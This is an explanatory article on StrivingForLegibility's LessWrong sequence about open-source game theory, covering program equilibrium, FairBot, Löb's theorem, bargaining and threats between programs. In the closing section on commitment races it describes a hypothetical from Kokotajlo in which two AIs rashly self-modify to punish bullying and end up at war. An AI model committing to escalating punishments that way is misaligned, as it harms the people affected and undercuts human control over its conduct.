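# StrivingForLegibility on open-source game theory and program equilibrium

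## The author, the sequence, and games between programs that read each other

Open-source game theory is the study of games played by computer programs that can read each other's code. In ordinary game theory, players choose for themselves, often without seeing what the others choose. In an open-source game, each player delegates the choice to a program, which can read all the other programs' code before it acts. This lets two strangers who meet only once cooperate reliably, even when each has a selfish reason to cheat.

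StrivingForLegibility is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, an online forum for essays about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The author's main work on the subject is *Delegative Decision Theory*, a sequence of 18 posts that ran from 21 December 2023 to 30 January 2024. It starts from the question "What sorts of software should we delegate our decision-making to?" Decision theory is usually about how an ideal agent ought to choose, but a decision theory for software must also be something a computer can run. According to the title of the opening post, a decision theory can be rational or computable, but not both.

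Programs that cooperate by reading each other first appear in the third post. The next four posts cover optimization, and when it is safe to let a process search for the highest-scoring option. From the eighth post on, the sequence is mostly about games. It covers when a player should decline the most profitable reply, what threats are good for, how decisions can depend on each other, and how ideas about justice and the design of rules fit in. The second-to-last post, *To Boldly Code*, includes a story in which two programs, AliceBot and BobBot, negotiate for their owners. They settle on a joint commitment that each owner thinks captures about 96% of the achievable social benefit, and the owners then receive a message reporting a surplus of $959,608,188.31. Later in 2024 the author wrote two more sequences, *Geometric Utilitarianism* and *The Math of Geometric Utilitarianism*, about a way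 to weigh many people's interests together.

StrivingForLegibility's posts on the topic drew a modest response. In September 2026, LessWrong's *Open Source Game Theory* page listed 22 posts, ten of them by this author. Those ten had between 6 and 41 points (the site's tally of readers' votes) and at most four comments each. Six had no comments, including the highest-scoring one, *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (2024). By comparison, a 2013 post announcing a tournament between programs had 75 points and 236 comments. The author's latest post on the page is from January 2024, but posting on the topic has increased, with other people adding nine posts in the first eight months of 2026.

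### The $100 machine

The usual test case for these programs is the Prisoners' Dilemma, which StrivingForLegibility describes using money. Two players, Alice and Bob, each decide whether to put $100 into a machine. If one puts in $100, the machine pays the other $200. Putting the money in counts as cooperating and keeping it as defecting.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | Alice +$100, Bob +$100 | Alice −$100, Bob +$200 |
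| **Alice defects** | Alice +$200, Bob −$100 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gains $100 by cooperating too and $200 by keeping her money. If Bob defects, she loses $100 by cooperating and nothing by defecting. Defecting leaves her $100 better off in both cases, because the $100 she puts in only benefits Bob. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation, meaning that it pays better whatever the other player does. Bob is in the same position, so both defect and get nothing, when each could have gained $100.

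A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player would gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, because in each of the other three boxes at least one player is cooperating and could gain $100 by defecting.

The dilemma doesn't depend on money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has a version with hats. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each must either keep their cap or give it away. As in the version with money, each player holds something worth more to the other.

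### Tennenholtz's program

In *Social Choice Theory and Logical Handshakes* (2023), StrivingForLegibility's solution is for Alice and Bob to have programs decide for them and to give each program the code of both programs. This creates a larger game in which the moves are programs.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) is the standard treatment of that larger game. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others stay the same. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, but the moves those programs make may not be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

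Tennenholtz builds on an observation from John von Neumann's work on computer design in the 1940s. A program is a set of instructions, and it is also a file, which other programs can read and compare with themselves. That is enough to write the following:

*If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If Alice and Bob both submit this text, each program finds a match and cooperates, and each player gains $100. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program finds a difference and defects. Bob's program can then defect, which gets him $0, or cooperate, which costs him $100. Either way he does worse than the $100 he would have gained by submitting the original text. A cleverer replacement wouldn't help him, because Alice's program only compares the two texts, without predicting what Bob's program will do.

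The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies cooperation between AI systems, discussed its history with Daniel Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). He recalled that someone first proposed the setting in about 1984, that others reinvented it perhaps three times, and that all of these early papers arrived at this same program.

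Cooperation is only one of the possible results. Two programs that defect no matter what they read are also in equilibrium, since nothing Bob submits will change what Alice's program does. In general, as StrivingForLegibility notes, a program equilibrium can reproduce any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Tennenholtz goes further and works out exactly which payoffs programs can sustain, for any number of players. The answer depends on each player's threat point, which is the best payoff a player can still get after all the others have picked whatever moves, possibly random ones, hurt that player most. Programs can sustain a set of payoffs if two conditions hold:

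- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that some combination of moves, random or not, produces them.
- They are individually rational, meaning that every player gets at least their threat point.

No other payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium.

The proof uses a longer version of the exact-copy program. Everyone submits the same text, which lists an agreed move for each player and the moves the others make to punish any player who deviates. Each copy has access to its own player's number, so identical texts can produce different moves. A copy compares every other program with itself and makes the agreed move if they all match. If player 3's program differs, for example, the copy makes its punishing move against player 3. A lone deviator therefore gets no more than the threat point, and the agreement gives at least that much. The argument covers only one deviator at a time, so it does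 not show what happens if two players change their programs together.

Economists have similar results, known as folk theorems, for games that the same players repeat. In those games, the threat of retaliation in later rounds keeps players cooperating. Programs can cooperate in a single round because each one reads the others' code before it moves.

For the $100 machine, this allows much more than the even split. The threat point is $0 for both players, since the worst Bob can do to Alice is keep his money, and her best reply is to keep hers. In one possible pair of programs, Alice's always pays in and Bob's pays in only half the time, with the usual punishment for any change to the text. Alice pays $100 and receives $200 half the time, so she breaks even on average. Bob receives $200 and pays $50 on average, so he gains $150. Alice gains nothing, but she cannot do better by submitting another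 program. The theorem therefore shows that programs can enforce a very lopsided bargain as firmly as a fair one, but it gives no way to choose between them.

### Why exact matching breaks

A more immediate problem with the exact-copy program is that it defects against equivalent programs that are written differently. If Alice and Bob both write the program but Bob types an extra space, both programs defect and neither player gets anything. Oesterheld gave Filan another example, in which one person writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". A human reader can see that these are the same rule, but a program that compares characters treats them as different.

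Players who can talk beforehand can avoid the problem by agreeing on a text and pasting it in. The problem returns when people write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, for jobs more complicated than a choice between two actions. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason, and they look for programs that treat any two counterparts the same if they behave the same way.

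A looser text check is not clearly better. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words and treated them as a sign that it would cooperate. Oesterheld remembers that the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

It is also hard to say which differences between programs are harmless. Filan points out that the two wordings above behave differently, since each cooperates with copies of itself and defects against the other. Even a rule based only on behaviour could therefore distinguish them. Oesterheld concedes that robustness, as researchers in this area use the word, is still an intuition. Most of them find it compelling, but nobody has formalised it as a solution concept. The intuition suggests that a program should respond to what its counterpart will do, regardless of how the counterpart's code is worded.

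### Four ways two decisions can be related

A program that responds to what its counterpart will do runs into a puzzle, because the counterpart may be trying to do the same. StrivingForLegibility approaches this by asking what information each decision has about the other. Clock time is beside the point. If Alice chooses on Monday and Bob on Tuesday without hearing what Alice did, game theorists still call the choices simultaneous. The author uses "strategic time" for the order in which information flows, and lists four possible relations between two decisions, A and B:

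- No information flows either way, and the choices are simultaneous.
- B can depend on the result of A, so A comes first.
- A can depend on the result of B, so B comes first.
- Each can try to depend on the result of the other.

The first three are familiar, but none of them fixes the $100 machine for players who are free to choose when their turn comes. If Bob sees Alice's choice before he chooses, he still does $100 better by keeping his money, whatever she chose. Alice can foresee this, so she keeps hers.

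The fourth relation is what the author calls a strategic time loop. It cannot occur in an ordinary simultaneous game, where by definition neither player knows the other's choice when making their own. Game theorists already assume that players reason perfectly, and a perfect reasoner in Alice's position may well predict that Bob will defect, but she still cannot make her choice depend on the one he actually makes. Programs that can read each other's code have the information to do so. StrivingForLegibility says they have "logical line-of-sight" to each other, meaning that each has enough information about the other's decision to work out its result while both are still deciding.

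The author tried to fit these loops into compositional game theory, a mathematical framework that builds large games out of small ones and draws them as boxes joined by arrows of information. Choices flow forward and payoffs flow back. The rules allow a forward arrow to bend backward but don't allow a backward arrow to bend forward. StrivingForLegibility has the impression that the framework's designers meant to exclude such loops.

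Loops are easy to confuse with Nash equilibria because in both cases the players' choices are stable and consistent with each other. The author distinguishes them by what each player knows when choosing. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who learned the other's choice afterwards would not regret their own. Alice defects, learns that Bob defected too, and is content to have kept her money, but she didn't base her choice on his. In a loop, Alice's program predicts what Bob's will do and chooses its move based on that prediction, and Bob's program does the same with hers.

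The case against mutual cooperation was that Alice could switch to defection and collect $200 while Bob's $100 stayed in the machine. That holds if Bob's choice is fixed. But if Bob's program cooperates only when it has worked out that Alice's will cooperate, her switch makes Bob's program defect too, and she can't get the $200. Mutual cooperation is still not a Nash equilibrium of the $100 machine, but it can be the result of a program equilibrium.

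Tennenholtz's program achieves mutual cooperation without a loop, because its move depends on the other program's text and not on the other program's move. This makes it easy to analyse, but it also means that an extra space in the other program's text is enough to prevent cooperation. StrivingForLegibility's main example of a program that does enter a loop is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

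## How one program's choice can depend on another's

The obvious way for a program to find out what another will do is to run it. But suppose Alice and Bob both submit the rule "run the other program and copy its move". Alice's program simulates Bob's, which simulates Alice's, which simulates Bob's again, and so on, so neither program ever chooses a move. Two well-known approaches avoid this regress. Caspar Oesterheld's programs still use simulation but stop it at a random point, while FairBot uses proof instead.

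### Simulation with a random stop

Oesterheld's program, εGroundedFairBot, follows this rule:

*With a small probability ε, cooperate straight away. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.*

If both players submit this program, each program in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending the chain. With ε at 1%, the chain is 100 programs long on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the program it ran, so both players' programs always cooperate.

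Copying also removes the reason to cheat. If Bob submits a program that cooperates with probability q, Alice's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the $100 machine, Bob receives $200 whenever Alice's program pays in and loses $100 whenever his own does, so his average gain in dollars is:

200(ε + (1 − ε)q) − 100q = 200ε + (100 − 200ε)q

As long as ε is below one half, Bob's average gain rises with q, so he does best by always cooperating, which gains him $100. When ε is 1%, a program that always defects gains only $2 on average. Alice loses $1 on average to such a program because of the random stop.

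### Löb's theorem and FairBot

FairBot avoids even that loss. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), it searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic is enough because numbers can encode programs and every step of their execution.

Two FairBots seem stuck in a circle, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It looks as consistent for both proof searches to fail as for both to succeed. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

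In fact both programs cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ" and ⊢ φ for "the system proves φ". The theorem is:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem shows that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S itself. The system can therefore prove this implication only for statements it can already prove, although one might expect a trustworthy system to prove it for every statement.

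Now let A mean "Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and B mean "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Alice's".

1. From the programs' code, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Each cooperates exactly when there is a proof that the other does.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. By step 1, (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, so ⊢ A ∧ B.

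The system proves that both programs cooperate, so both searches succeed and each player gains $100. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving this.

Step 5 can feel like a trick, so here is where its proof comes from. Write E for A ∧ B, "both cooperate". Logicians can build a self-referential sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ is provable, then E". Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that Ψ is provable. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of E, and by step 4, a proof of E makes E true. So if Ψ is provable, then E, which is what Ψ means. The system has now proved Ψ, so Ψ is provable, and E follows.

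A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. Suppose Bob submits a different program. Alice's FairBot pays in only if it has a proof that Bob's new program will pay in too, and if the axioms prove only true statements, it will. So Bob can never collect $200 while keeping his own money. The most he can get is $100, which he was already getting with FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) splits the argument into the same two parts, showing that cooperation happens and that deviating gains a player nothing.

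This solves the problem of the extra space. The proof depends on what the programs do, so FairBot cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. It also cooperates with Oesterheld's program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses this kind of mixed pairing. Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate if and only if FairBot cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates if it can prove that it cooperates, and Löb's theorem again implies that it can.

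### PrudentBot

FairBot earns less than it could against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. FairBot easily proves that CooperateBot will pay in, so it pays in too and gains $100, but it would have gained $200 by keeping its money.

Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot collects the $200. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so it fails the second test and PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with another PrudentBot, since each passes both tests. Like FairBot, PrudentBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

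The second test needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. An inconsistent system proves everything, so any proof that Peano Arithmetic does *not* prove something would also show that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used the weaker axioms for both tests, it could not cooperate even with itself.

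Barasz and colleagues show that a program of this general kind can cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot only if it checks how its opponent treats a third program.

### Which prediction to look for

StrivingForLegibility uses two other programs to show what can go wrong when a choice depends on a prediction. ContrarianBot tries to do the opposite of its counterpart by defecting if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and cooperating otherwise. Suppose it plays against itself and finds a proof that it will cooperate. It then defects, so its proof system has proved something false. If the system proves only true statements, no such proof exists, and ContrarianBot cooperates. "ContrarianBot cooperates with itself" is therefore true but unprovable in that system, like the sentence in Gödel's incompleteness theorem that in effect means "this sentence has no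 proof".

This shows that a proof search can handle a loop with no consistent prediction. The search finds no proof, so the program plays its default move. But ContrarianBot's default is a bad one. Against DefectBot, ContrarianBot also finds no proof of cooperation, so it pays in and loses $100.

RaifBot reverses FairBot's rule. It defects if it can prove that its counterpart will defect, and otherwise cooperates. A designer might choose it over FairBot to give strangers the benefit of the doubt, but two RaifBots defect against each other and both get nothing. The proof is the one for FairBot with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Each RaifBot defects if there is a proof that the other does, so a proof that both defect would make both defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

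Critch and colleagues point out that two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. They suggest that such organisations move from RaifBot-like policies to FairBot-like ones before opening up their inner workings.

StrivingForLegibility's lesson is about software design. It is natural to build one module that predicts what others will do and another that chooses the best response. But both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be self-fulfilling predictions, and what the first module looks for can determine which one comes true. The author therefore proposes a "logical crystal ball", a module that works out what another program would output, with three inputs:

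- the program to analyse
- the input that program will receive
- a list of acceptable outputs, with the most desirable first

The module looks for the highest-ranked output on the list that it can prove the program will give, and returns the proof. If it finds no proof, it returns an error message explaining why. When the outputs are amounts of money or probabilities, a list would be endless, so one function describes which outputs are acceptable and another describes which are preferable.

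In the Prisoners' Dilemma, both players can put cooperation at the top of the list. The list helps less when Alice and Bob prefer different self-fulfilling predictions, as they might when dividing a sum of money. They then face a bargaining problem that better prediction alone will not solve.

### Proofs of limited length

The FairBot described so far has unlimited time and could search forever if there is no proof to find. A practical version has to stop at some point. Critch and colleagues study versions of FairBot and RaifBot, called DUPOC and CUPOD, that look only for proofs of up to k characters. The results above still hold if k is large enough, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). If k is too small, the programs can behave very differently. For example, a RaifBot limited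 to ten characters cooperates with DefectBot, because even the simple proof that DefectBot always defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

A limited FairBot also cooperates only with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. If Bob's program would cooperate but its code is too complicated to analyse within the limit, FairBot defects against it.

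Researchers disagree about how much of the theory holds for limited programs. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems do, with the right settings. Critch and colleagues said it was unclear whether existing logic could establish limited versions of every program in that family. They could not settle even FairBot against RaifBot, but conjectured that FairBot defects and RaifBot cooperates, as happens with unlimited proofs. In the unlimited case, FairBot would have to prove that RaifBot's search fails in order to predict that RaifBot will cooperate, and the system cannot prove that about itself. RaifBot has the same difficulty predicting that FairBot will defect. Both fall back on their defaults, and RaifBot loses $100.

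Proof search can also be slow, because checking every possible string of characters takes exponentially longer as proofs get longer. Oesterheld has argued that simulation is more efficient. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. But the details of that proof depend on how each program is built, so designers have to trade speed against the variety of programs they can handle.

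The self-referential sentence Ψ bothered Critch and colleagues, who called the explanation somewhat unsatisfying and asked whether a clearer proof was possible. "Payorian" cooperation, named after James Payor, does without Ψ. Each program cooperates if it can prove "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate", or □(□E → E) in symbols. The argument is short:

1. If E is provable, then so is the weaker statement □E → E.
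2. By the programs' code, a proof of □E → E makes both cooperate. So □E → E.
3. Steps 1 and 2 are themselves a proof of □E → E, so both programs cooperate.

The LessWrong member transhumanist_atom_understander posted *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* in March 2026, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot* in July, and *Is there only one FairBot?* in August. For programs with unlimited proofs, the July title is right. By Löb's theorem, □E → E is provable exactly when E is, so the Payorian condition amounts to having a proof that both programs cooperate. FairBot needs only a proof that the other program cooperates, but given the programs' code, the two conditions are equivalent. Payor's argument is therefore a simpler route to the same behaviour.

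### Leverage between games

Programs that can predict each other can also respond to what the other would have done in a different game. StrivingForLegibility builds up to this with an ordinary example, in which Alice and Bob play the $100 machine and then an Ultimatum game for $1,000. A coin flip decides which of them proposes how to split the $1,000. The other player accepts or rejects the offer, and both get nothing if it is rejected.

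In the second game, each player can withhold something the other wants unless the other behaved as asked in the first. Suppose Alice pays into the machine. If Bob paid in too, she treats $500 each as a fair split of the $1,000. If he kept his money, she is $200 worse off than if he had paid, so she asks for $700 and leaves him $300. She offers this split when she proposes, and when Bob proposes, she rejects worse offers often enough that he gains nothing by making them.

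Bob gets $600 if he cooperates ($100 from the machine and $500 from the split) and $500 if he defects ($200 from the machine and $300 from the split), so cooperating is better. The same holds for Alice if Bob follows the same policy. Both end up with $600, and this is a Nash equilibrium even though neither reads any code.

StrivingForLegibility notes that deterring Bob requires a second game worth at least $200. Bob gains $100 by defecting, and the most Alice can take from him is his half of the stakes. Compensating Alice for her full $200 loss requires a game worth at least $400. If the game is worth between $200 and $400, Alice can deter Bob from defecting but can't recover all her losses if he defects anyway.

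### Seeing into a game that never happened

In the second version of the example, Alice and Bob write programs, and a coin flip decides which of the two games they play. On heads, the programs play the $100 machine game without seeing each other's code. On tails, they play the Ultimatum game with full access to each other's code. The machine game then never happens, but Alice's program can work out what Bob's program would have done in it and adjust its demands. This is "logical line-of-sight" to a hypothetical decision. All the information comes from Bob's code, so none has to pass between the two branches.

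Let p be the probability of playing the machine game. If both programs would cooperate, Alice's average gain is 100p + 500(1 − p). If Bob's would defect, she needs some extra amount x in the Ultimatum game to do equally well:

−100p + (500 + x)(1 − p) = 100p + 500(1 − p)

x = 200p / (1 − p)

With a fair coin, x is $200, the same as when the games follow one another. As p rises, Alice needs more because she has fewer chances to collect. She already expects $500 of the $1,000 at stake, so she can take at most $500 more, which makes full compensation impossible above p = 5/7, or about 71%. StrivingForLegibility puts the limit at p = 5/6, where x reaches the full $1,000, but that sum includes the $500 she already expects.

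The 5/6 threshold is still correct for deterrence. Bob gains $100 by defecting in the machine game, or $100p on average. If Alice takes everything in the Ultimatum game, he loses his $500 share, or $500(1 − p) on average. The average gain and loss are equal at p = 5/6.

| Chance of the machine game | Extra Alice needs for full compensation | Bob's average gain from defecting | Bob's average loss if Alice takes everything |
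|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 5/7 | $500 | $71 | $143 |
| 4/5 | $800 | $80 | $100 |
| 5/6 | $1,000 | $83 | $83 |
| 9/10 | $1,800 | $90 | $50 |

At 4/5, for example, defecting would cost Bob $20 on average, so he has reason to cooperate. If he defected anyway, Alice would average $120 instead of $180, even after taking the full $1,000.

The example also shows why a diagram of causes can miss part of a game's structure. Neither branch causes anything in the other, but what Alice's program would do on tails gives Bob's program a reason to cooperate on heads. In StrivingForLegibility's terms, the open-source game comes *after* the closed one in strategic time. If the programs could read each other's code in both branches, each game could depend on the other, which would create another loop.

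### Collateral

Leverage gives Bob a reason to cooperate, but doesn't protect Alice if he ignores it. Without seeing his code, she has to guess what he will do. If the games are played one after the other, she could pay into the machine, get nothing back, and then fail to agree on a split. She would lose $100, when she could have guaranteed herself $0 by keeping her money.

With collateral, Alice doesn't have to bet on Bob's cooperation. StrivingForLegibility defines collateral as something both players value that Alice can take for herself if Bob doesn't do his part. If it is worth $100 to her, she can pay into the machine without risking an overall loss. It also has to be worth more than $100 to Bob to deter him from defecting. Bob needs protection too, since Alice might take the collateral even if he cooperates. An escrow service, a legal system or a smart contract (a program that carries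 out an agreement automatically) can release it to her only if he defects.

StrivingForLegibility also suggests a less formal kind of collateral. If Alice regularly gives Bob a fair share when she could take more, his future shares can serve as collateral, because she can reduce them if he cheats her. She might even do this for someone else, by refusing to make a deal until Bob repays a debt to Carol.

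### Seeing through another program

Programs may also need to see decisions that weren't identified in advance as relevant. *Legibility Makes Logical Line-Of-Sight Transitive*, another of StrivingForLegibility's January 2024 posts on LessWrong, claims in its title that if programs are legible, one that can see into a second can also see into any decision the second can see into. Legible programs are built so that others can work out what they will do.

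For example, in the story from *To Boldly Code*, Alice designs AliceBot to base its move on a hypothetical negotiation with BobBot. Bob designs BobBot to look first at a different hypothetical game. The simulated AliceBot in that game stops with an error message, because the real AliceBot will ignore the game's result. BobBot then analyses AliceBot's code, finds that AliceBot's move depends on the negotiation, and works out what it should do in that negotiation.

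This works because Alice made both AliceBot and the negotiation easy to analyse. Otherwise, BobBot might learn that AliceBot's move depends on some calculation but be unable to work out the result. The story also gives BobBot a powerful, fast verification tool. With a limited proof search, each further dependency is one more thing to prove, so BobBot may fail to work out a decision that it could determine in principle.

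## Fairness, threats and commitments between programs

Programs that can enforce both fair and lopsided deals still need a way to choose between them. StrivingForLegibility describes such deals as joint policies, which specify what every player does in every situation the game can reach. Programs put a joint policy into effect with a "logical handshake", in which each plays its part only if it is sure the others will play theirs.

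To pick a joint policy, a program needs a rule for ranking outcomes for the group as a whole, which StrivingForLegibility calls a social choice theory. If Alice's and Bob's programs use the same rule, they can shake hands on whatever it ranks first. If Alice's rule ranks an even split first and Bob's ranks something better for Bob first, the handshake fails, and the programs need a policy for disagreement.

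### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

Suppose Alice proposes a split of $100 to Bob's program in an Ultimatum game. Under classical game theory, the program should accept even one cent, because rejecting the offer would leave it with nothing. But if it accepts any positive amount, Alice can read that in its code and offer only a cent. A program that rejects anything below a fair share avoids this, but it gets nothing when Alice, in good faith, considers a smaller share fair and offers that.

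StrivingForLegibility borrows a middle course, probabilistic rejection, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality who presents it as the practice of a fictional society called dath ilan. Bob's program accepts any offer that gives Bob at least his fair share, and rejects worse ones just often enough that Alice expects no gain from making them. If Bob thinks Alice's fair share is F and she asks for a larger amount D, his program accepts with a probability slightly below F/D, so she averages slightly less than F. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*'s example, $10 is at stake and an even split is fair, so the responder accepts a 6:4 split with a probability just under 5/6.

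In StrivingForLegibility's example, Alice and Bob each demand $60 of $100. Bob thinks Alice should get $40, so his program accepts her demand with a probability just under 40/60, or 2/3. Alice therefore averages just under $40. Bob gets $40 when his program accepts, so he averages just under $26.67. If both had always refused to take less than $60, they would have got nothing.

Alice gains nothing by demanding $60, because offering Bob the $60 he wanted would have left her with $40 for certain. But the programs lose the whole $100 a third of the time, and Bob would have done better to accept her offer. His policy pays only if proposers take it into account beforehand. The waste also grows quickly as the demands move apart:

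| Each player's demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $51 | 96% | $49.00 | $47.08 | $3.92 |
| $55 | 82% | $45.00 | $36.82 | $18.18 |
| $60 | 67% | $40.00 | $26.67 | $33.33 |
| $75 | 33% | $25.00 | $8.33 | $66.67 |

One reader objected that the policy works only if the proposer knows about it, and that a plain commitment to refuse unfair offers would then work just as well. In an open-source game, the proposer's program meets this condition because it can read the code. StrivingForLegibility answered the rest of the objection with the $60 example, where random refusal saves two thirds of the money that flat refusal would destroy. Neither point helps a player who cannot refuse. StrivingForLegibility concedes that if Alice can dictate the split, a selfish Alice takes all $100.

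### Chicken and the traffic light

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must go straight or swerve. StrivingForLegibility discusses a version with these payoffs, Alice's first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other, and would rather be the one who goes straight. If they can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which both choose at random. Let q be the probability that Bob goes straight. Alice averages 2(1 − q) by going straight and q by swerving. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which makes q = 2/3. Each driver therefore goes straight two thirds of the time and averages 2/3. StrivingForLegibility gives the correct average but reverses the probabilities, with each driver going straight a third of the time.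 That is not an equilibrium, because going straight would then average 4/3 and swerving 1/3.

In the equilibrium, the drivers make the same choice five times out of nine and get nothing. A traffic light that tells one to go straight and the other to swerve, with even odds, gives each an average of 1.5. Nobody has to enforce it, because if the light tells Alice to swerve, she expects Bob to go straight, so disobeying would get her 0 instead of 1. Programs can use any signal that both can see and neither can predict. StrivingForLegibility suggests creating one with cryptographic commitments, which let each side lock in a secret random number before either reveals its own.

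A signal alone can't secure cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma. If a light at the $100 machine signals both players to cooperate, Alice still does better by keeping her money, because the light doesn't make Bob's move depend on hers. A logical handshake creates that dependence. Programs can then use the signal to choose among outcomes and the handshake to enforce the choice, as long as each player does better than with no agreement.

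StrivingForLegibility suggests that "no agreement" could mean whatever the programs would do if they couldn't read each other's code. In Chicken, each player would then get 2/3. This baseline protects both players from terrible deals but does little to settle which deal is fair, because even a light that always sends Bob straight gives Alice 1, more than the 2/3 she would get without an agreement.

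### Why the best reply invites bullying

Now suppose Bob writes a program that always goes straight, and Alice's program discovers this. Its best response, the move that pays most against Bob's, is to swerve. StrivingForLegibility thinks a well-designed program should sometimes go straight anyway, for these reasons:

1. Bob chooses his program with an eye to how Alice's will respond.
2. If Alice's program always gives the best response, Bob does best with a program that always goes straight and makes this obvious.
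3. Alice should therefore judge a program partly by what it encourages Bob to write.
4. Her program can remove his reward by going straight often enough that he would have done better with the deal she considers fair.
5. Bob then does best by accepting that deal and making his acceptance easy to verify.
6. Learning about Bob's commitment doesn't harm a program like Alice's, because the knowledge doesn't force it to swerve.
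7. Agents race to commit only when they would lose by learning about each other's commitments first, so well-designed agents have no reason to race.

The fourth step uses probabilistic rejection again, treating Bob's program as the offer and swerving as acceptance. If Alice's program goes straight with probability r, Bob averages 2(1 − r), which equals 1.5 when r is 1/4. If she considers 1.5 each fair, her program should therefore go straight slightly more than a quarter of the time, so that Bob averages just under 1.5. Alice then averages just under 0.75, compared with the 1 she would get by always swerving.

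Going straight against Bob's program and rejecting an unfair split are both what game theorists call non-credible threats, because carrying them out leaves a player worse off than abandoning them. Yet Yudkowsky's ideal agents ignore certain threats, reasoning that nobody will make a threat that never works. StrivingForLegibility therefore needs a way to tell which threats are worth making and which to ignore, and proposes asking whether the other player's best response would lead to a socially optimal outcome.

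The result therefore depends mostly on the social choice theory. StrivingForLegibility acknowledges that someone could define fairness by bargaining power, which would make it "fair" for powerless agents to get nothing. Bob could similarly defend always going straight. StrivingForLegibility prefers to treat others as if they had at least some bargaining power, because anyone would want that treatment if the positions were reversed.

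The fourth step also assumes that Bob's choice responds to Alice's. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder because no policy of hers could have kept it off the road. Bob therefore gains if he can make his program look like the boulder, as though he had written it without considering how Alice's would respond.

### Commitment races

In a commitment race, each agent hurries to bind itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents are prone to such races if they care only about the expected consequences of their actions. On this account, they are bullies, because they make threats whenever the victim might give in, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats. As a group, such agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing early, as in Chicken, where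 the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

The danger is that agents commit to incompatible things. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One defines bullying as any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

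These two AIs made roughly the kind of commitment that StrivingForLegibility recommends, but with much harsher penalties. Neither set out to exploit anyone. Their disagreement would have done far less damage if the penalties had been just large enough to deter, but an AI that commits in a hurry may not have worked that out yet.

StrivingForLegibility's reply to the problem draws on updatelessness. An updateless agent starts by choosing a policy that covers every situation, based on its initial beliefs (its prior), and keeps to it whatever it learns later. It wouldn't swerve just because it learned that Bob had committed to going straight, so StrivingForLegibility expects it to stay out of commitment races.

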